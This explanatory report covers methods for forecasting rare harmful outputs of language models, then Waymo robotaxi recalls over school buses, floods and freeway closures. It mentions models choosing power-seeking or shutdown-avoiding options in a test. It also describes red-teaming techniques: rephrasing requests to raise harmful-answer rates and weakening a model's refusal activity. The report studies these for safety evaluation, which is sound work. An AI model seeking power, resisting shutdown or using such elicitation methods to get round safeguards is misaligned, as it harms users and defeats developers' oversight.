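The same calculation is easier to follow in powers of ten. The probabilities 10^(−6) and 10^(−5) have exponents of 6 and 5 (ignoring the minus sign), and on the fitted line each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 5/6. The next two exponents are therefore 4.17 and 3.47, so the forecast is 10^(−3.47), or 3.4 in 10,000. If the probability had kept growing tenfold at each step, the forecast would have been 10 in 10,000. Continued tenfold growth would eventually produce probabilities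 above 1, which the fitted line cannot do.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the example. It matters most when someone who finds an effective query can reuse or share it.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. To forecast it, testers find where the line reaches that threshold. In the example, the line reaches 1% at about one query in 100 million, which is the forecast frequency of queries that produce the behaviour at least 1% of the time.

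The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when every query looks safe. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, that chance is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues then measured the probability of a specific harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

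The baseline fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Like the bell-shaped driver models that Chen and colleagues criticised, the baseline probably fails because ordinary cases determine the shape of its curve, which makes the tail wrong.

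If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% of the line's forecasts must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The average error for worst-query risk fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The smaller test probably did worse because the ten highest of 100 scores are only the top tenth and may not show how the extreme tail behaves.

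In a second set of experiments, which involved no attempt at misuse, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The method's advantage was smaller on questions where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which are the cases where developers would most need a forecast. On those questions, the error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

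They also ran a smaller experiment, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each query so that any wording of the dangerous information could count. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst-query risk would exceed 50%.

None of these forecasts covered more than about a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use is a millionfold increase, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such numbers, but they found that its tendency to overestimate grew with the size of the increase being forecast.

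### The probability of a rare output over random inputs

Other research estimates how often random inputs cause a particular output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) always take the model's most probable next token, so the output for a given input isn't random. The probability they estimate is therefore the sum of P(x) over a failure region, the set of inputs x that produce the target token.

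"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of input, such as random strings of English words or fragments of computer code. To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source. They chose target tokens that the models produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and gave each method only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random testing to be useful. The reference probabilities are themselves rough at the bottom of this range, since an output with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

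The most accurate methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely and used importance sampling to correct for the search. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the model's internal state for each of the 65,000 random inputs and split each state into two uncorrelated parts. It combined every first part with every second part to produce about 4.3 billion artificial states, then counted how many would lead to the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

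Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more than overestimates. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the better importance sampling method and 2.16 for the recombined states. Giving the same well-chosen number for every token scored 2.62. A loss of 1.48 is what an estimate would get if it were about four times too low or 11 times too high, and 2.62 corresponds to about five times too low or 36 times too high. The best method was clearly informative, but far from precise.

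Some estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers would not know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and dropped the adjustment. It reported that for the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no input that produced the token and so returned zero.

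Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance can be split into six successive one-in-ten chances. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombined states, which were usually too high, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the loss weighted underestimates heavily, the estimates from recombined states did better because their errors were mostly overestimates.

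One advantage of methods that work on internal states is that, in principle, they can estimate an output's probability even when no search could find an input that leads to it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can practically reverse. The probability of a chosen output is still easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

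These experiments are still very different from the failures that worry developers. The target was always a single token, which a filter could block, and each input token was drawn independently. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and estimates the probabilities of rare properties of whole answers.

### Tail risk for a single query

Angell and colleagues leave the query fixed and estimate its elicitation probability for any answer that a judge would call harmful. To avoid sampling tens of thousands of answers, they create an unsafe version of the model by weakening a pattern in its internal activity that is associated with refusal. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by

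(probability under the original model) ÷ (probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would take 10,000 attempts on average to produce one harmful answer.

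The unsafe version must stay fairly close to the original. If it usually gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, a few samples carry nearly all the weight and the estimate is unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore adjust how strongly they alter the model, and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens of an answer.

The results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many. This comparison is a weak check for the rarest behaviour, because a query with a true elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out queries that produced none. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm.

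The method also showed how much the exact wording of a query matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One request to Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in eight million, while its most harmful rephrasing had 28%. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such differences, but fresh samples confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per query, 11% of the original requests produced a harmful answer from this model, compared with 61% of their worst rephrasings. A small change in wording can therefore trigger a harmful answer, and a low estimate for one version of a request is weak evidence about the others.

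Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Angell's team split the rephrasings at random, so nearly every original request with rephrasings in the second group also had some in the first. The second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first, so the prediction needed hardly any extrapolation.

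The three approaches answer different questions:

| Study | What they estimate | Cost of an estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Highest elicitation probability among many queries | 100 to 1,000 queries | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time |
| Wu and Hilton | Share of random inputs that produce a given token | About 65,000 runs of a tiny model | Typical loss equal to an estimate 4 times too low or 11 times too high |
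| Angell and colleagues | Elicitation probability of one query | 500 to 1,000 answers | Close to results from 10,000 ordinary samples |

Developers could combine the first and third by using the unsafe version to measure each test query and then extrapolating from the ten highest scores. For 1,000 queries with 500 answers each, this would take half a million answers. This combination also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have.

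Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer directly, but many current models reason at length first. The probability that such a model gives a particular answer depends on every line of reasoning that could lead to it, so it can't be calculated from a single run. Angell and colleagues suggest sampling and weighting the reasoning together with the answer, but they have not tested this.

### Queries unlike any in the sample

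Extrapolation requires the highest scores in the test to belong to the same trend as the highest scores in use. This can fail even if both sets of queries come from the same distribution. Suppose a rare cluster of queries, with a total probability of ε, is much riskier than the rest. The chance that a test of m queries contains none of them, while n queries in use contain at least one, is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

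In the earlier example, suppose one query in 50,000 has unusual formatting that makes the model give the harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 queries in use have an 86% chance of containing at least one. If one does appear in use, the worst query's true chance of producing the harmful answer is 50%, about 1,500 times the forecast of 3.4 in 10,000. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores might still lie exactly on a line, since they all come from ordinary queries, so a good fit is no evidence that the unusual queries don't exist.

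Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' chatbot messages that a public dataset labels as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the worst case was too low. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

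Jones and colleagues had found mostly overestimates. A likely reason for the difference is that a single model, following one set of instructions, wrote all their queries about a given substance, so these were probably more alike than messages from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the method tends to overestimate when the scores do follow a straight line. The estimate i/(m + 1) makes the highest test scores look slightly less rare than they typically are, so the forecast score rises too quickly with the number of queries. On real messages, this bias was evidently too small to offset the errors that led to underestimates.

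A more flexible curve can help if the tail bends, but not if the test set is missing a cluster, because the test scores contain no information about that cluster. More test queries help only if there are enough to include the cluster, which in the example would take about 150,000 queries by the rule of three.

The distribution can also change between the test and actual use. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of difference and still have very different worst cases. In one experiment, they tried to extract a secret password from a model. When they forecast the success of the stronger attacks from the mildest ones alone, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to a model. A query that was very rare during testing may become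 common once people learn that it works, as with the ring trick in Go.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of queries into a small test and a simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password experiment, the training cut the squared error about 60-fold on held-out passwords and made the worst attacks far less effective. On the toxic messages, a version that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of about three. But the training set has to contain the rare kinds of query, so the method does not protect against kinds that nobody has collected.

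Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. A query from an unseen cluster would then score far above the line, and developers would know that their forecast no longer holds. If the model happened to refuse that query, they would learn of the danger before it caused any harm.

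## Incident and recall records from robotaxis

Monitoring after release also reveals what triggers defects in driving software. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect and the remedy in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo filed several of these reports about its robotaxis in 2025 and 2026.

The reports do not show which parts of Waymo's software are trained models and which are rules written by engineers, so a weakness they describe could lie in a model, in a rule, or in how the two work together. The reports are still useful as examples of how ordinary traffic triggers hidden weaknesses, but they are not enough to work out what share of robotaxi failures comes from machine learning.

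### Stopped school buses

When a school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers in Texas must then stop and stay stopped.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the feature was already present when a software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a problem. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

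The insufficiency was that the car could put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped. The old predictions had apparently never made the two conflict at a school bus, so the weakness had no effect. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles did not test how the feature would behave with predictions that did not yet exist.

The first known event was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then steered around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). These may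 be the same event, although Waymo said the car slowed and NHTSA said it stopped.

In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and traced the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its next regular update, and it installed the correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations that Waymo attributes to the defect. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents. In one, according to the district's letter as reported by NPR (2025), the car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road.

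The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children get on and off buses. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall, in an email that NHTSA later published (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the correction was sufficient, but it agreed to a recall (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the defect.

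### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the correction, a Waymo car with nobody inside passed another school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

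The bus was picking up students in daylight and clear weather on a street with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the people who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

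A school bus with its signals on was the trigger in both September and January, but it exposed different weaknesses. In September, the software gave too much weight to getting out of the way. In January, the car stopped correctly, but the software apparently could not confirm that the signals were active, and the human check meant to resolve the uncertainty failed. Correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented the January failure. A camera on the side of the bus would record much the same thing both times, a car that stops or slows and then drives past. The NTSB could distinguish the two events only because it learned what query the car had sent and how the agent had replied.

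The counts disagree partly because the school district counts every illegal pass, while Waymo's recall report counts only those the company attributes to one defect. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin had issued 20 citations to Waymo by 5 December, so at least eight of these were not among the 12 in Waymo's report. Some may have come after 14 November, the last date Waymo listed, and others may have had a different cause.

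### Incidents after the correction

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. NHTSA will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

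Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The article also notes that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the incident rates before and after the remedy.

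If most of the incidents happened after the correction, it could still have removed most of the danger, or very little of it, depending on how long a period the later incidents cover. Suppose the earlier incidents all happened in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November. If the later ones happened in the 15 weeks before the beginning of March, a majority would mean that the weekly number fell by less than 40%. If they were spread over the whole 50 weeks until the query, the weekly number could have fallen by as much as 80%. School holidays and the growth of the fleet would change these figures, and the absence of citations since March does not prove that there were no incidents.

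Some later incidents, such as January's, may also be unrelated to the defect that Waymo corrected. If so, the repair could have worked as intended and still left children at risk from other weaknesses.

### How often it happened

In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, so the exposure was

2 million × 9 = 18 million miles.

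Twelve citations in 18 million miles is one per 1.5 million miles. Because the count is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one per 0.9 million miles to one per 2.9 million. The estimate includes some miles that cars drove after receiving the correction.

At this rate, the fleet would receive a citation about every five days. But if Waymo had tested the release on ten cars that each drove 1,000 miles a week, the average wait for a citation would have been almost three years.

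Citations undercount events because someone has to see the car, record it and decide to issue one. The event of 22 September, for example, did not lead to a citation. Austin is unusually good at catching offenders because it fitted cameras to all 519 of its school buses in 2024, and citations for illegal passing soon followed, according to School Transportation News. Atlanta's schools also reported Waymo's cars to the police. The Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, and other districts did not respond to Education Week (2026). Waymo's cars may have driven better in those cities, or perhaps nobody was recording them. If only one event in four led to a citation, there were 48 events, or one per 375,000 miles.

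A rate per mile is also the wrong measure of how badly the software handles school buses. Most miles involve no stopped school bus at all, especially at night, at weekends and in the summer. The software's own contribution is the share of meetings with an active school bus that end in an illegal pass. To calculate it, one has to know how often Waymo's cars meet a school bus with its signals on, which Waymo could count from its own logs but did not include in the recall report. Two invented figures show how much depends on it:

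| Active school buses met | Meetings in 18 million miles | Citations per meeting | Chance that 50 staged meetings reveal the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 5,000 miles | 3,600 | 1 in 300 | 15% |
| One per 50,000 miles | 360 | 1 in 30 | 82% |

A modest track test with a parked school bus would probably have exposed the defect before release in the second case, but probably not in the first. There, the test would also have to reproduce whatever made the software calculate that the robotaxi was blocking the bus, and a stationary bus on an empty track might not do that.

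The rate per encounter with a school bus is also the right basis for comparing robotaxis with human drivers, who pass school buses too, as the five other vehicles in Austin did. Waymo's safety board considered data on human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the company gave no figures in its report.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this behaviour, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A car that enters deep water can go out of control.

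The car detected the water but responded wrongly, slowing down without stopping, so a better water detector would not have solved the problem. Waymo did not explain in the report why the software responded this way.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain as a first remedy. It changed its maps and weather-related controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, but this did not change that response. On 11 May the permanent remedy was still under development, and NHTSA asked for an amended report once Waymo could describe it (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

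Such a restriction makes the trigger less likely in use but does not change the failure region. Suppose Waymo's cars would normally encounter a flooded fast road once in ten million miles, and the restriction prevents 95% of these encounters. The rate then falls to one in 200 million miles, an improvement that took less than a day. But a car that encounters a flood is no more likely to stop than before. The remaining 5% would be the floods that a weather forecast is least likely to predict, such as one from a burst water main on a dry day.

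Restricting service is a sensible first response because engineers can do it before they understand the cause. It works poorly as a permanent fix, since the company gives up trips and depends on good map and weather data in every city it serves.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's difficulties with construction zones show that a company may have to reimpose a restriction after lifting it. In 2026, Waymo twice stopped or limited its cars' freeway driving, resumed it both times, and had to stop it again in November.

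| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, corrected the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
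| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide |

The spring incidents led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo attributed the defect to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much importance to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These insufficiencies have the same trigger but require different repairs. The June software improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote assistants could do more for a car that had entered a closed lane.

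The autumn incidents came after all these changes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Shortly afterwards, a Waymo car briefly drove onto a freeway shoulder to try to pass police officers who were slowing all the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the freeway service an imminent hazard to public safety.

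Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, and the remedy for now is again to keep them off freeways.

Some of the reliability theory assumes that every repair succeeds, and the repeated incidents are further evidence against that assumption. But they do not show which part of the June repair fell short. The software may still have failed to recognise some kinds of closure, a later release may have introduced a new weakness, or the cars may have met more construction as the service grew. To choose between these explanations, we would need the number of closed lanes that Waymo's cars met and handled correctly in each period, the same kind of figure that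 is missing for school buses.

The incidents are also not all independent. Of the 24 in the table, 15 happened on three days. Waymo's cars all run nearly the same software, so if one mishandles a lane closure, the next to pass is likely to do the same. Fifteen human drivers would seldom all make the same mistake. The incidents therefore provide less information about the variety of dangerous closures than 24 independent ones would, and a sudden cluster is a poor basis for estimating a weekly rate.

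On the same day as the new freeway recall, Waymo filed another for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected the software. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that the difficulty in such cases is social, because drivers have to recognise that a person has temporarily replaced the usual rules. The cars had also stopped and then moved too soon at school buses. The two defects might share a cause, but the public accounts are not detailed enough to tell.

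### What field records can establish

Incidents in service have a great advantage over simulation results because they show that the trigger can occur in real traffic and what its actual consequences were, without depending on how realistically a simulated driver behaves. In one incident, a car drove past a school bus while a student was in the road, and no collision occurred.

A fleet tends to encounter common triggers before rare ones. At two million miles a week, a defect that appears once in 1.5 million miles will show up in less than a week. One that appears once in 100 million miles will take about a year, and by then the company will have replaced the software several times. Incident records therefore contain many common triggers, such as school buses and road works, but few of the rare ones central to the heavy-tail argument. A short list of recalls is not evidence that few rare triggers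 exist.

The defects a company discovers in the field also depend on where it operates. Waymo's cars could not encounter a freeway closure until the company offered freeway trips, and a fleet that has never operated through a northern winter has no record of failures in deep snow. Any expansion of the service is therefore partly a test, and it can expose passengers and other road users to undiscovered defects.

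Causes are the least certain part of these records. Waymo has the software, the sensor data and the engineers, so NHTSA's published account of a defect is largely the company's own. In the three recall reports described above, Waymo left the field for the cause blank and put any explanation elsewhere. The school bus report describes the mechanism fairly fully, the construction report lists two causes joined by "and/or", and the flood report gives no cause. A manufacturer also has an incentive to describe a defect narrowly, because a narrow defect is easier to declare fixed. Waymo's explanations may still be true. The school bus account fits the timing of the events and is specific enough for an investigator with access to the software to check.

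Independent investigations can fill some of the gaps. The NTSB used video to reconstruct the January incident and found that human error had played a part, which nobody could have learned from a citation. But it had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account in March, and it cannot investigate every incident in such detail.

### Edge cases, remote assistants and the safety record

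Koopman objects to companies that dismiss an embarrassing incident as unimportant by calling it an "edge case". Stopped school buses are common on American roads, but they can still be edge cases in Koopman's sense, which depends on the training data. Koopman also doubts retraining, citing a news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars on school buses. The January incident suggests one possible reason for the failure, which is that more examples of school buses would not directly improve a human assistant's judgement.

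Koopman nevertheless considers remote assistants indispensable for robotaxis, except under very restricted conditions. For this to be safe, the car has to request help when it needs it, and the assistant needs an accurate picture of the scene and enough time and control to resolve the problem. The assistant's mistakes also have to be rare, because the car usually cannot detect them. For example, if an assistant wrongly reports that a traffic light is green, the car cannot be expected to detect the error before it enters the junction.

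Waymo's incidents illustrate different parts of this list. In January the car requested help, and the assistant gave the wrong answer. In Phoenix the software did not recognise the closure signs, so they did not trigger a request for help.

A simple calculation shows why it matters so much that the car asks. Consider only situations that the car would handle wrongly by itself. If it asks for help in a share a of them, and the assistant fails in a share e of those requests, the share that still goes wrong is

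(1 − a) + a × e.

Suppose the car asks for help 90% of the time and assistants fail 2% of the time. Then 11.8% of the situations still go wrong, and halving the assistants' failures through better training would reduce this only to 10.9%. If the car asked 99% of the time instead, the share would fall to about 3%, and assistants' mistakes would cause most of the remaining failures. But asking more often requires more assistants and gives each of them more routine questions to answer. Koopman also warns that many cars could need help at once, for instance during a power cut, when there may not be enough assistants to respond in time.

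Waymo defends its service with its overall safety record. After the school bus incidents, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Rivers reports that the company also puts its rate of serious crashes at 95% below that of human drivers. If these figures are right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent many injuries, and taking the cars off the road because of the school bus defect might cause more harm than it prevented.

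A fleet with a good overall safety record can still have a serious weakness, though. In an invented example, human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over some large distance, one of them at a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars cause five over the same distance, two of them at school buses. Waymo's cars then have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but twice as many at school buses. Waymo has reported no collision from the school bus defect, but its overall record cannot rule out such a pattern, because crashes at school buses make up only a tiny part of the total.

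Koopman also takes little comfort from the lack of collisions, writing that "getting lucky doesn't scale". Waymo pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses, so luck was not the only protection. But nobody outside the company can estimate how often that protection would fail next to a bus full of children, either.

Fast repairs matter more as a fleet grows. Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. If each car drove as far as Waymo's cars did a year earlier, the fleet would cover about 13 million miles a week. At its old rate, the school bus defect would then produce nearly nine citations a week. The larger fleet would probably reveal such a defect within a day or two of its release. But Waymo took eight weeks from the first known event to correct every car, and in that time the larger fleet would have received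 about 70 citations.
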